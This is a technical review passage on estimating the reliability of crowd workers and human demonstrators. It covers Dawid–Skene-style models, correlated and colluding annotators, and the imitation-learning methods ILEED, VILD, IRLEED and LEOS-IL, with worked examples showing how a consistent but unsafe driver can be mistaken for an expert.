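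One test of the cluster model used simulated answers from 100 workers to 1,000 yes-or-no tasks. Honest workers were right about 91 percent of the time on average and adversarial ones about 9 percent. With 100 labels from each worker, both the cluster model and Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels accurately, even when nearly half the workers were adversaries. With 2 or 10 labels from each, Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the cluster model stayed accurate. The simulation suited the cluster model because there really were two kinds of worker and the adversaries erred independently of one another. The share of adversaries also went no higher than 50 percent, the point at which an assumption that the average worker beats chance fails.

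Sometimes there is more than one defensible answer, and a group that looks unreliable has merely understood the task differently. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, do without a single true label. For each task they estimate how many others gave answers close to worker i's, and they model this group size as

group size of worker i on task k = λᵢμₖ + noise

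where λᵢ is the worker's reliability and μₖ is the clarity of the task. A reliable worker, on this definition, is one who tends to end up in large groups.

The model was tested on 402 Mechanical Turk workers, who sorted images, chose the most beautiful ones and counted objects. One picture contained 65 small human-shaped drawings. Most workers counted about 65, but some answered zero, presumably because they didn't count drawings as humans. The average over all workers was 53.7. Using only the five, ten or twenty workers with the highest λ gave 65.

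Welinder and colleagues' model, which Tian and Zhu ran for comparison, also arrived at 65 from most random starting points. It returned 0 from a poor starting point because it treated the workers who had answered 0 as the reliable group. That error also lowered its estimate for another picture, of 27 apples, from 26 to about 24. Tian and Zhu's method cannot make this error because it needs no starting point and always ranks the larger group higher.

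That stability comes from favouring the larger group, whether or not it is right. Tian and Zhu acknowledge that their assumption fails if all the workers collude, or if a hard task leads most of them to the same wrong answer. They defend it by arguing that the point of crowdsourcing is to ask the crowd. This defence is weaker for demonstrations, because drivers whose trips end up in a dataset were not voting on how to drive. If most of them roll through stop signs, a model that relies on group size will rate rolling through as the reliable behaviour.

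### Workers who make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes harm these models most because they directly violate the assumption of conditional independence. Suppose worker A is right 90 percent of the time and workers B and C are each right 70 percent of the time, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. If they err independently, the agreements are 0.32 for A with B and for A with C, and 0.16 for B with C, and the three-worker formula recovers the right accuracies.

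Now suppose the same instructor trained B and C, and on some fraction f of the items they give a single shared answer, right or wrong. The shared answer is still right 70 percent of the time, so neither worker's accuracy changes, and nor does their agreement with A. But their agreement with each other rises to f + 0.16(1 − f). The formula divides by this number when it estimates A and multiplies by it when it estimates B or C:

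w_A² = 0.32 × 0.32 / C_BC

w_B² = 0.32 × C_BC / 0.32 = C_BC

| Items with a shared answer | Agreement of B and C | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

*Effect of shared answers on the three-worker estimates. The true accuracies are 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B and C throughout.*

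The ranking reverses once B and C share about 19 percent of their answers. If they share all of them, the formula gives both perfect reliability. The three agreement rates between pairs are just enough to determine the three reliabilities, so there is no additional measurement that could reveal the problem.

A fourth worker, D, can expose correlated errors. Let D be right 80 percent of the time and err independently of the others, and let B and C share 30 percent of their answers. Estimating A's reliability from B and D gives w_A² = 0.64, while using B and C gives 0.25. Because these estimates conflict, some workers' errors must be correlated, but we can't tell whose. The same answers would arise if B and C erred independently with an accuracy of 0.82, while A and D, with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.69, tended to be right or wrong together.

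The two accounts give every pattern of answers exactly the same probability, so even unlimited data could not show which is right. The first ranks A and D above B and C, and the second reverses that order. Assuming that workers beat chance, the usual remedy for the missing sign, doesn't help because every worker beats chance in both accounts. With a larger crowd, an analyst could prefer the account in which the fewest people share mistakes, but that assumes shared mistakes are rare, which is doubtful for people who learned to drive in the same town.

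### Colluders and a little outside knowledge

Researchers have studied the worst case, in which some workers deliberately coordinate their answers. Unsafe demonstrators rarely intend sabotage, but they may share habits, and methods that withstand arbitrary behaviour would also withstand shared habits, provided the methods' other conditions hold.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) assumes that honest workers follow the Dawid–Skene model and do better than chance. Adversaries may answer however they like and cooperate, but they see only the items, not the honest workers' answers. The method looks for a pattern in how often workers agree. Under the Dawid–Skene model, each honest worker corresponds to a list of K² numbers, and the agreement rate between two honest workers is found by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the results. The honest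 workers' agreement rates therefore lie in a space of at most K² dimensions, however many workers there are, while the adversaries' agreement rates with one another need not fit in that space.

A clustering algorithm can use this pattern to split workers into two groups if there are more than K² honest workers with distinct confusion matrices (at least five for a yes-or-no task). To decide which group is honest, Traganitis and Giannakis need either one worker they already trust or the assumption that most workers are honest. With a trusted worker, the honest group can in principle be a small minority. They then combine the other group's answers into a single vote instead of discarding them, so forty colluders count as one additional worker.

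Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, allow the unreliable workers to know how the reliable ones behave. Workers rate the quality of items, and a fraction α of them are reliable, meaning that they err independently and roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. The others may do anything. The manager also rates a few items personally. The aim is to find the best fraction β of the items, to within an average quality loss of ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about

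1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each worker and 1/(βε²) from the manager

If there are about as many items as workers, neither number grows with the size of the crowd. Reliable workers resemble one another, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of the crowd. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, the manager has at most five clusters to check against a few of their own ratings.

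When fewer than half the workers are reliable, the manager's ratings are necessary. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that adversaries could copy the reliable workers' behaviour with the items shuffled, praising item 7 wherever the reliable workers would praise item 12. The two groups would then be equally large and statistically identical, so only a judgment from outside them could show which to trust. A safety team in the manager's position would therefore need to be able to recognise safe actions, at least in a small sample.

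Such a sample also has to include hard tasks. Kurve and colleagues model a worker's skill separately from their intention, and mix in probe tasks whose answers are already known. Their simple adversary answers wrongly whenever skilled enough to know the right answer and guesses otherwise, so even easy probes can expose this worker. They also model a craftier adversary, who answers wrongly only on harder tasks and so would look honest on easy probes, but their experiments include only the simple kind.

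## Estimating demonstrators' expertise while learning the policy

A crowd-worker model such as Dawid and Skene's needs several people to answer the same question. Beliaev and colleagues applied the idea to imitation learning and named three ways demonstrations differ from labels: demonstrators may not visit the same states, each state depends on what the person did before, and the best policy may spread its probability over several actions. All three affect what a model can infer when two people act differently.

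### From labelling to acting

Two people steering a robot arm will almost never pass through exactly the same joint angles and camera images, so we can't count how often they agree. A model has to generalize from one state to similar ones, which a policy network can do. The network predicts what a good demonstrator would do in a state that perhaps only one person visited, and the model compares that person's action with the prediction. The policy replaces the hidden true labels in crowd-worker models, so the model has to learn the policy and people's expertise at the same time.

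The comparison is more reliable when demonstrators' recordings cover more of the same situations. If one driver recorded only motorways and another only village streets, the policy's predictions for each type of road would come largely from the driver who recorded it, so each driver would look like an expert on their own roads.

The second difference is that a demonstrator's early mistakes affect which situations they are later judged in. A driver who brakes late ends up in a different state, usually a harder one, whereas a crowd worker who mislabels a photograph still gets the same next photograph as everyone else. The clone has this problem too. A small error takes it into a state that the recordings cover thinly, where it is more likely to make another error, and so on. Researchers call this compounding error.

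Disagreement between demonstrators is weaker evidence of a mistake when several actions are right. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a crowd-worker model that assumes one true answer per item has to count half of them as wrong, but a policy can give each action a probability of one half.

### How ILEED describes a demonstrator

Beliaev and colleagues' "Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" (ILEED) assumes that there is a single best policy π* and describes people by how closely they follow it. This can vary from state to state, because someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming.

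ILEED represents this with two lists of d numbers. The state embedding f(s), which a neural network computes from the state, says how much each of d hidden skills matters there. The demonstrator embedding ωᵢ says how good person i is at each skill. Nobody names the skills in advance. The expertise of person i in state s is

ρᵢ(s) = σ(⟨f(s), ωᵢ⟩)

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

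The next step turns expertise into behaviour. When there is a fixed menu of A actions, ILEED models the person's policy as a mixture of the best policy and uniform noise:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/A

A demonstrator with expertise ρ = 1 follows the best policy exactly, and one with ρ = 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the best policy is a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), and ILEED divides the variance of each one by ρ. An expertise of 0.25 therefore makes each curve twice as wide. The curves keep the same centres, so a poor demonstrator's actions are spread around the same values as a good one's, but more widely.

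ILEED is closely related to the one-coin model of crowd workers. Suppose there are two actions and the best policy always takes the same one. A person with expertise ρ then takes it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so ρ is the reliability w from that model, except that it cannot be negative. ILEED resolves the problem of the missing sign by assuming that nobody does worse than chance. If people fall into two opposed camps, it cannot represent one camp as reliably wrong.

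Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The state embeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the first state requires skill 1, the second requires both skills and the third requires skill 2. In the first state, the best policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and demonstrator 1 does the same. Demonstrator 2 lacks skill 1 and has an embedding of −1.79 for it. This gives an expertise of σ(−1.79) = 0.14 in that state, which changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the third state, the roles are reversed.

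With plenty of data, plain cloning averages the two people and gives the first state's best action a probability of 0.6. ILEED can recover the correct 0.8, and training favors this solution because it fits the recordings better. Its average log-likelihood per action is −0.807, against −0.865 for cloning.

### Fitting the policy and the people together

Training replaces the unknown π* with a network π_θ and minimises the same kind of loss as cloning, except that each action is scored under the policy of the person who took it:

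L(θ, φ, ω) = −(1/N) Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

Here φ stands for the weights of the network that computes the state embeddings, and πᵢ comes from the mixture formula with π_θ in place of π*. If every ρ equals 1, this is the cloning loss.

Differentiating the loss shows how ILEED discounts people. For a fixed menu of actions, a recorded action pulls on the policy just as it would in plain cloning, but multiplied by a weight

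q = ρπ_θ(a | s) / [ρπ_θ(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/A]

which is the probability, on current estimates, that the action came from the best policy rather than from noise. Say there are four actions. If the policy already gives the recorded action a probability of 0.7, the weight is 0.96 for a person with expertise 0.9 and 0.41 for a person with expertise 0.2. If the policy gives it only 0.05, the weights are 0.64 and 0.05.

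The expertise estimates depend on the same weights, q. When each person has a single expertise for all states, the best-fitting value is the average of q over that person's actions. People whose actions have high probability under the policy get higher expertise estimates, and their actions then have more influence on the policy. This is the same loop as in expectation-maximisation, although ILEED runs it by gradient descent.

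Discounting can make a policy less safe by suppressing good behavior that only a low-expertise demonstrator shows. If an erratic driver is the only one who stops for a particular kind of hazard, the policy gives stopping a low probability and the driver has low estimated expertise, so the recordings of those stops get almost no weight.

A loop like this can also settle on a poor solution. Beliaev and colleagues tested restarting training from different random points and keeping the run with the highest likelihood. They used small simulated grid worlds and ten demonstrators who acted at random up to half the time. In a world with obstacles to avoid, the learned policy beat the average demonstrator in 37 percent of trials with one run and 84 percent with 20 runs. It beat the best demonstrator in 11 percent of trials with one run and 29 percent with 20.

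### When the best policy can be recovered

A loss is proper if the true answer achieves its minimum, and strictly proper if nothing else does. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED's loss is proper if demonstrators behave according to the model and the network can represent the best policy. The loss isn't strictly proper, because a policy can look like a noisy version of a more decisive one.

The first state of their example shows this. The best policy takes the three actions there with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. We would get the same probabilities by taking the first action 70 percent of the time and choosing uniformly at random among all three the other 30 percent. So the recordings from that state would fit equally well if the best policy always took the first action, demonstrator 1 had an expertise of 0.7 instead of 1, and demonstrator 2 had 0.10 instead of 0.14.

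The middle state rules out this explanation. Its embedding is the sum of the other two states' embeddings, so a demonstrator's score there, before σ is applied, must be the sum of their scores in the other two. Under the rival explanation, demonstrator 1 scores 0.85 in the first state and −1.79 in the last, which gives a score of −0.94 and an expertise of 0.28 in the middle state. Someone with that expertise would take the first action there at least 24 percent of the time, but demonstrator 1 never does.

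The general condition has the same form. Suppose the embedding of a state s₀ is a weighted sum of the embeddings of other states, with weights α₁ to α_r. A rival policy that fits the data equally well must divide everyone's expertise in state sₖ by a common factor Cₖ, which requires

σ⁻¹(ρᵢ(s₀)/C₀) = Σₖ αₖ σ⁻¹(ρᵢ(sₖ)/Cₖ) for every demonstrator i

If no choice of factors with C₀ ≠ 1 satisfies all these equations, and the same is true for every other state, only the best policy minimises the loss. Each extra demonstrator adds an equation, which makes it harder to construct another policy that also minimises the loss.

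This guarantee is fairly weak in practice. It assumes the true state embeddings are known, but ILEED has to learn them. To help with this, Beliaev and colleagues add a second training objective, in which a network predicts the next state's embedding from the current one and the action, but they found that it made almost no difference in their first grid-world experiment. The proof also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state. It doesn't cover the simpler version of ILEED in which each demonstrator has one expertise level for all states, because all states then have the same embedding and any common factor solves the equations.

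This ambiguity does not affect the choice between demonstrators, though. The factor is the same for everyone in a given state, so it changes how expert they all appear but not their ranking. A wrong ranking would have to come from poor optimisation, too little data, or demonstrators who do not behave as the model assumes.

### One competent demonstrator in ten

In their first experiment, Beliaev and colleagues simulated ten demonstrators, each of which followed a trained policy some of the time and otherwise acted at random. In the hardest population, one demonstrator followed the policy 99 percent of the time and the other nine followed it 1 percent of the time. In the easiest, all ten followed it 99 percent of the time. The experiment used four grid worlds: an empty room, a wall of lava with a narrow gap, a room with obstacles, and a locked door whose key the agent has to find.

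| World | Cloning, one competent | ILEED, one competent | Cloning, all competent | ILEED, all competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Lava | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Obstacles | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Unlock | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

*Average reward (at most 1) with one or all of ten demonstrators competent, from Beliaev and colleagues.*

It sounds remarkable that a model could follow one good demonstrator against nine bad ones without being told who was who. But the nine had nothing in common, because random actions do not add up to an alternative policy. In fact, if everyone fits ILEED's model for a fixed menu of actions, the pooled policy is

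π_pool(a | s) = ρ̄ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ̄)/A

where ρ̄ is the demonstrators' average expertise in that state, weighted by how much data each supplied. In this experiment ρ̄ is 0.108. With four actions and a best policy that always takes one of them, the pooled policy would give that action 33 percent and each of the others 22 percent. Given unlimited data, running a plain clone at a temperature near zero would therefore be enough, as in the chess example, without estimating anyone's expertise.

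Cloning presumably scored low because of limited data, a very small network, and any randomness left in the clone. Under these conditions, it helps to know whose actions to ignore. The test would have been much harder if the nine demonstrators had shared a bad habit instead of acting at random.

ILEED also beat cloning by 0.3 in two of the worlds when all ten demonstrators were equally good (right-hand columns of the table). Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than telling good demonstrators from bad ones, perhaps from being able to treat odd actions as noise regardless of who took them.

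Another test, which bears more directly on ranking demonstrators, simulated two populations with the same average expertise, one ranging from 0.15 to 0.85 and the other from 0.05 to 0.95. ILEED ranked the wider population without error, and its policy scored 0.86. It made some errors in ranking the narrower population, and its policy scored 0.73.

### Robot operators and chess players

Beliaev and colleagues tested their method on human data from robomimic's Square task, which has six operators graded by skill. They gave each operator a single number that widened or narrowed the policy's Gaussians, then compared the result with the cloning scores Mandlekar and colleagues had reported for a network with a memory of recent steps.

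| Operators | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 |

*Success rate in percent on the Square task, from Beliaev and colleagues.*

ILEED scored higher on average, 66.4 to 61.6 percent, but its advantage shrank as the operators' skill became more mixed, which is odd for a method that works by telling good demonstrators from bad. The gain was about 7 points when both operators had the same grade, about 4 when there were two grades, and zero with all six operators, the case most like a real dataset of mixed quality.

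This could be because two operators with the same grade can still differ, or because the full dataset is three times the size of a single-grade one, which may leave less for any method to fix. The scores are also averages over only three training runs, with standard deviations of up to about 7 points. Still, the results don't show that ILEED identified the weaker operators. Beliaev and colleagues don't report expertise estimates for the six operators, which would have shown whether it did.

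"Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" reports expertise estimates for chess. It uses endgames with only kings and pawns from about ten million Lichess games, played by people rated between 1000 and 2000, and sorts the players into five groups by rating. ILEED's training data labeled each move with its group but didn't indicate which groups were stronger.

| Rating group | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
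|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated expertise | .9207 | .9274 | .9298 | .9328 | .9329 |

*From Beliaev and colleagues.*

The model ranks the groups in the correct order, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. This is the paper's best evidence that the model can rank people by skill without access to their ratings. But the estimates span a narrow range, and the top two groups differ by only 0.0001. Beliaev and colleagues point out that small differences in accuracy can correspond to large differences in rating.

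The test was also easier than finding weak players in an archive. The experimenters had already used the ratings to form the groups, so the model had five demonstrators with a vast number of moves each, whereas a real archive has many thousands of players with a few games each. The noise model may also fit chess better at low ratings than at high ones, as *Transcendence* suggested, which might explain why the top two groups nearly tie.

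The chess policy was poor but better than a plain clone. Its moves worsened its position by an average of 3.27 pawns, by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 4.00 for the clone and 12.30 for random moves.

### Three people with different skills

Beliaev and colleagues found that letting each person's expertise vary by state worked no better in their first three experiments than using a single number per person. They designed a fourth experiment in which this variation should matter.

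One experiment placed three of the grid worlds (the locked door, the lava and the empty room) one after another and used three simulated demonstrators, each an expert in one world. In the other two worlds, each demonstrator acted well with probability β and otherwise at random.

| β | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
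| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

*Average reward in the three-skill task, from Beliaev and colleagues.*

When the demonstrators were nearly helpless outside their own world, the learned policy far outperformed all of them by following a different person in each world. At β = 0.01, plain cloning scored 0.10. ILEED with one expertise value per person scored only 0.19, because one value can't represent being excellent in one world and random in two others. A version with state embeddings but no demonstrator identities also scored 0.10, so this gain, unlike some of the earlier ones, clearly came from knowing who gave each demonstration.

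The benefit disappeared as the demonstrators became more alike. With three competent demonstrators, ILEED scored slightly lower than they did and about the same as cloning, which scored 0.88.

For safety, estimates of expertise are more useful when they vary by state. A driver might be excellent on motorways and careless near schools, and excluding that driver altogether would waste good motorway data. The experiment shows that a model can make such distinctions when the states divide cleanly and the bad behaviour is random. Beliaev and colleagues note that they had not yet checked how the estimates relate to true expertise when it varies by state.

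### VILD: good intentions, noisy execution

A rival method appeared two years before ILEED. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, supposed that every demonstrator intends the right action and that the worse ones execute it badly. Their method, VILD, treats the intended action a as a latent variable drawn from the best policy. The recording contains only the executed action u:

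u = a + noise, with noise drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Cₖ

The covariance Cₖ describes how large demonstrator k's errors are, so a small covariance means high expertise. This resembles ILEED's widened Gaussians. Tangkaratt and colleagues justify using a Gaussian on the grounds that human motor errors are roughly Gaussian.

The larger difference is that VILD uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour and then trains a policy to earn that reward by trial and error. The policy practises in the states its own mistakes lead to, which reduces compounding error. Tangkaratt and colleagues also tried fitting their noise model by supervised learning alone, without the reward or the practice. This version was more robust to poor demonstrations than plain cloning but performed much worse than VILD.

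When learning the reward, VILD also uses its expertise estimates to sample each person's recordings in proportion to the inverse of their error variance, so someone whose errors are a fifth as large as a colleague's is sampled 25 times as often. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports a score of 4,559 with this sampling and 1,848 without it on a simulated running task with ten demonstrators of varying noisiness. The best method tested that did not estimate expertise scored 1,244. On a simulated humanoid with the same kind of noise, however, VILD did better without the sampling.

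The estimated covariances ranked the simulated demonstrators correctly but were less accurate for the worst ones. To test VILD with a wrong noise model, Tangkaratt and colleagues generated poor demonstrators for a moon-landing game by altering a good policy's parameters, which does not produce Gaussian errors. VILD still gave the three best demonstrators smaller covariances than the three worst. This is encouraging because an altered policy may repeat its mistakes. But the best demonstrators were all small variations on one good policy, so they agreed with one another.

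They also ran VILD on crowdsourced recordings of people moving a simulated robot arm. It performed better than most alternatives, but they report only how well the policy did, not whether the model ranked the people correctly.

The drawback of VILD is that it needs practice, which took up to five million steps in these tests. In a simulator, this takes only computing time, but if a car had to practise on public roads, its mistakes could endanger other people.

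### IRLEED: people who want slightly different things

ILEED and VILD cannot describe someone who is precise but wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) criticise ILEED for treating demonstrators as noisy approximations of experts. Their method, IRLEED, models each person's imprecision, as the earlier methods do, and separately models a personal bias in what that person is trying to achieve.

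Let r be the true reward. Demonstrator i acts as if the reward were r + εᵢ, and chooses actions with probability

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a))

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the long-run value of action a when judged by the reward r + εᵢ, and βᵢ is the person's precision. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the three-skill task.) At βᵢ = 0 the person acts at random, and as βᵢ grows they settle on whichever action they value most. A driver who cares too much about arriving early and too little about the risk of a crash would have a large bias εᵢ and possibly a high precision too. If all the biases are zero and the model ignores how actions lead to later states, IRLEED becomes ILEED.

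IRLEED's extra flexibility improved results in tests. On the same kind of moon-landing game, with simulated demonstrators who were precise but biased, both methods learned from recordings alone. ILEED's policy scored 85 percent of what the best demonstrator scored, and IRLEED's scored 114 percent. When the demonstrators were imprecise but unbiased, the gap was smaller, with ILEED at 106 percent and IRLEED at 118 percent. In a simple grid world, IRLEED's policies scored on average 30 percent more than those of standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all demonstrators as one.

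It is difficult to separate the shared reward r from person i's bias εᵢ, because the recordings of that person depend only on the sum r + εᵢ. Adding a quantity to the shared reward and subtracting it from everyone's bias has no observable effect. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the model could even set the shared reward to zero and give each person a separate one. To prevent this, they penalise large biases, assuming that people's rewards differ only slightly from a common one. They offer no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

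In the simplest case, where the demonstrators are equally precise and the method penalizes the squared size of their biases, the penalty is smallest when the shared reward is the average of the individual rewards. This average is accurate if the biases cancel out, as they tended to in the simulations, which drew each demonstrator's biases at random. But suppose seven drivers in ten undervalue the risk of a crash by one unit and the other three judge it correctly. The shared reward then undervalues the risk by 0.7 units, and the three careful drivers appear the most biased.

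| Method | What a worse demonstrator does | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| ILEED | Follows the best policy with more random noise | Recordings |
| VILD | Intends the best action but executes it less exactly | Recordings and practice |
| IRLEED | Pursues a somewhat different reward, less precisely | Recordings, with or without practice |

*How the three methods describe a poor demonstrator.*

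### Habits that are not noise

ILEED and VILD both assume that a worse demonstrator is a noisier version of a better one, and IRLEED treats noise as one of two ways a demonstrator can fall short. Beliaev and colleagues leave notions of suboptimality "beyond noisy action distributions" to future work, and Tangkaratt and colleagues say something similar. Pan and colleagues object that real people may consistently struggle with one skill without acting randomly overall. In their tests with such structured errors, ILEED did about as well as plain cloning.

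An unsafe habit fits the assumption badly because it is regular. For example, one driver keeps a gap of about 2.0 seconds to the car in front but is a little inattentive, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Another consistently tailgates at 0.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both supply the same amount of data. We fit a model in which everyone aims at the same gap μ but has their own variance, which is what ILEED and VILD reduce to here if the policy is a single Gaussian.

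If driver i has an average gap mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ, the best-fitting variance for that driver is

vᵢ = sᵢ² + (mᵢ − μ)²

and the best μ is the one that makes the sum of ln vᵢ as small as possible. Setting μ to the careful driver's 2.0 seconds gives −1.0. Setting it to the tailgater's 0.8 gives −4.1, a much better fit. The model therefore takes tailgating as the standard, and assigns the tailgater a variance of 0.01 and the careful driver one of 1.69. By this measure the careful driver is the one nobody should copy.

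It takes three such careful drivers to outweigh one tailgater's more regular driving. With only one or two, the policy still learns to imitate the tailgater, and VILD's sampling would make this worse because it would draw most of its examples from the tailgater.

The model treats people who miss the target by little as experts, and the tailgater's gaps cluster so tightly that they look like a target. Rating the tailgater as an expert is therefore correct under the model's assumptions. Regularity often does come with skill, which is presumably why the model ranked the chess groups in the right order, but a regular gap can still be too short to stop in.

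A more flexible policy changes the outcome but doesn't improve it much. ILEED's policies can contain several Gaussians, which allows more than one action to be right in the same state. If the data include enough careful drivers, the best fit may use one Gaussian for their following distance and another for the tailgaters'. In that case, neither group looks especially noisy, and the cloned policy tailgates part of the time.

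## Using demonstrator identity as the training label

The tailgater passed for an expert because the model could describe bad driving only as noisier driving. Pan and colleagues remove that restriction. Their method, LEOS-IL (Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning), assumes that all the demonstrators share two policies, a good one and a bad one, and the bad one may be as regular as the good one. Demonstrators differ only in how much they use each. If a proportion αᵢ of demonstrator i's state–action pairs comes from the good policy, then

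ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ_good(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_bad(s, a)

where each ρ gives the frequency of a pair in that demonstrator's or policy's behaviour. The proportions are unknown, and so is the source of each pair. The only label is the name on the recording, so LEOS-IL trains on that.

### Guessing who did it

A demonstrator's name can carry information about quality because the frequencies of acts from the same policy vary together across people. *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (Roberts, Mani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with insects. If caterpillars and butterflies are plentiful in the same places and scarce in the same places, we might conclude that they belong together even though they look nothing alike. Similarly, if the drivers who roll through the most stop signs also tailgate the most, rolling and tailgating probably come from one policy.

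LEOS-IL takes its technique from Lu, Lei and colleagues (*Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*, 2021). One of their examples uses patient records from regions with different rates of illness, where nobody has marked which patients are ill. They train a classifier to predict which region a record came from, then convert its prediction into the probability that the patient is ill.

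Suppose driver A follows the good policy 90 percent of the time and driver B 30 percent, and both supply the same amount of data. A then supplied 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent, of the acts that only the good policy produces, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 percent, of the acts that only the bad policy produces. The best possible classifier for identifying the driver will therefore give A a probability between 0.125 and 0.75, and the closer it is to 0.75, the more likely the act is to be good.

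Many acts lie in between because both policies produce them. Let f be the probability that a pair is good, on the assumption that good and bad pairs are equally common overall. The classifier's probability for A is then

p = (0.1 + 0.8f) / (0.8 + 0.4f)

and solving for f gives

f = (0.8p − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.4p)

A pair that the classifier attributes to driver A with probability p = 0.7 has an 88 percent chance of being good. If both drivers had followed the good policy 60 percent of the time, p would be 0.5 for every pair, whether good or bad.

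LEOS-IL builds the conversion into the network. The network computes f, and a fixed final layer turns it into a probability for each demonstrator:

Tᵢ(f) = μᵢ[(αᵢ − α′)f + α′(1 − αᵢ)] / Σⱼ μⱼ[(αⱼ − α′)f + α′(1 − αⱼ)]

Here μᵢ is demonstrator i's share of the data, and α′, which Pan and colleagues set to 0.5, is the proportion of good pairs assumed when computing f. Training compares these probabilities with the names on the recordings. Lu and colleagues prove that if the proportions αᵢ are correct and the network is flexible enough, the best fit gives the true f for every pair.

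### Learning the proportions as well

Lu and colleagues assume that the proportions are known, since unlabelled data cannot determine them without further assumptions. Pan and colleagues estimate them in a loop that resembles expectation-maximisation. They start each demonstrator's αᵢ at a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 and train the network with those values. They then set each αᵢ to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with f above 0.5, and repeat.

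The loop can collapse, giving every demonstrator nearly the same estimate. If all the αᵢ are equal, the bracketed terms in the formula cancel and Tᵢ(f) = μᵢ whatever f is. The loss then no longer depends on the scores, so the network can't learn from it. Pan and colleagues restart the loop from new random values whenever the variance of the estimates falls below 0.0005. But if the demonstrators really are similar, even perfect estimates would fail this check. For example, six people spread evenly from 0.08 to 0.12 would have a true variance of about 0.0002.

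The other failure is the label swap, the same problem as the missing sign in the crowd-worker models. When α′ = 0.5, replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ and every f with 1 − f leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. For the two drivers, proportions of 0.1 and 0.7 with rolling as the good act fit as well as 0.9 and 0.3 with stopping as the good act. Because the random starting values are symmetrical around 0.5, a swapped result should be about as likely as a correct one.

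Pan and colleagues correct the swap by asking an expert to check the predicted labels of five pairs. If most are wrong, they flip all the labels. Checking one pair worked about as well. On one of their simulated tasks, policies trained after one check scored 5,434 and 5,810 under two sets of conditions, compared with 6,085 and 5,932 after five. One check is enough when nearly all the labels are right or nearly all are reversed. If 90 percent of the labels are correct and the expert makes no mistakes, checking one randomly chosen pair would lead to the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, and using the majority of five would do so about 1 percent of the time.

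Knowing how two demonstrators compare could replace the expert's answers. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires knowing only which of two datasets contains more positive examples. The method labels everything in that dataset positive and everything in the other negative, briefly trains a classifier on these labels, and uses it to select the examples with the most credible labels. It then uses those examples to estimate the proportion of positives in every dataset. A supervisor who knows that one operator is more careful than another could supply this comparison without judging individual actions.

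### Six simulated demonstrators

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which a simulated body such as a four-legged "ant" has to move forward. For each task they trained an agent with the true reward, then used its final version as the good policy and an early version as the bad one. They created six demonstrators per task, each with 5,000 pairs drawn from the two policies in a different proportion. The proportions were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other.

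With the wide spread, the method recovered the proportions with an average error below 0.004, and the scores classified more than 99.9 percent of pairs correctly. With the narrow spread, the estimates were too high. On the ant task, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 instead of 0.05 to 0.15. The estimates were still in the right order on every task, so they may be enough for choosing which demonstrators not to imitate.

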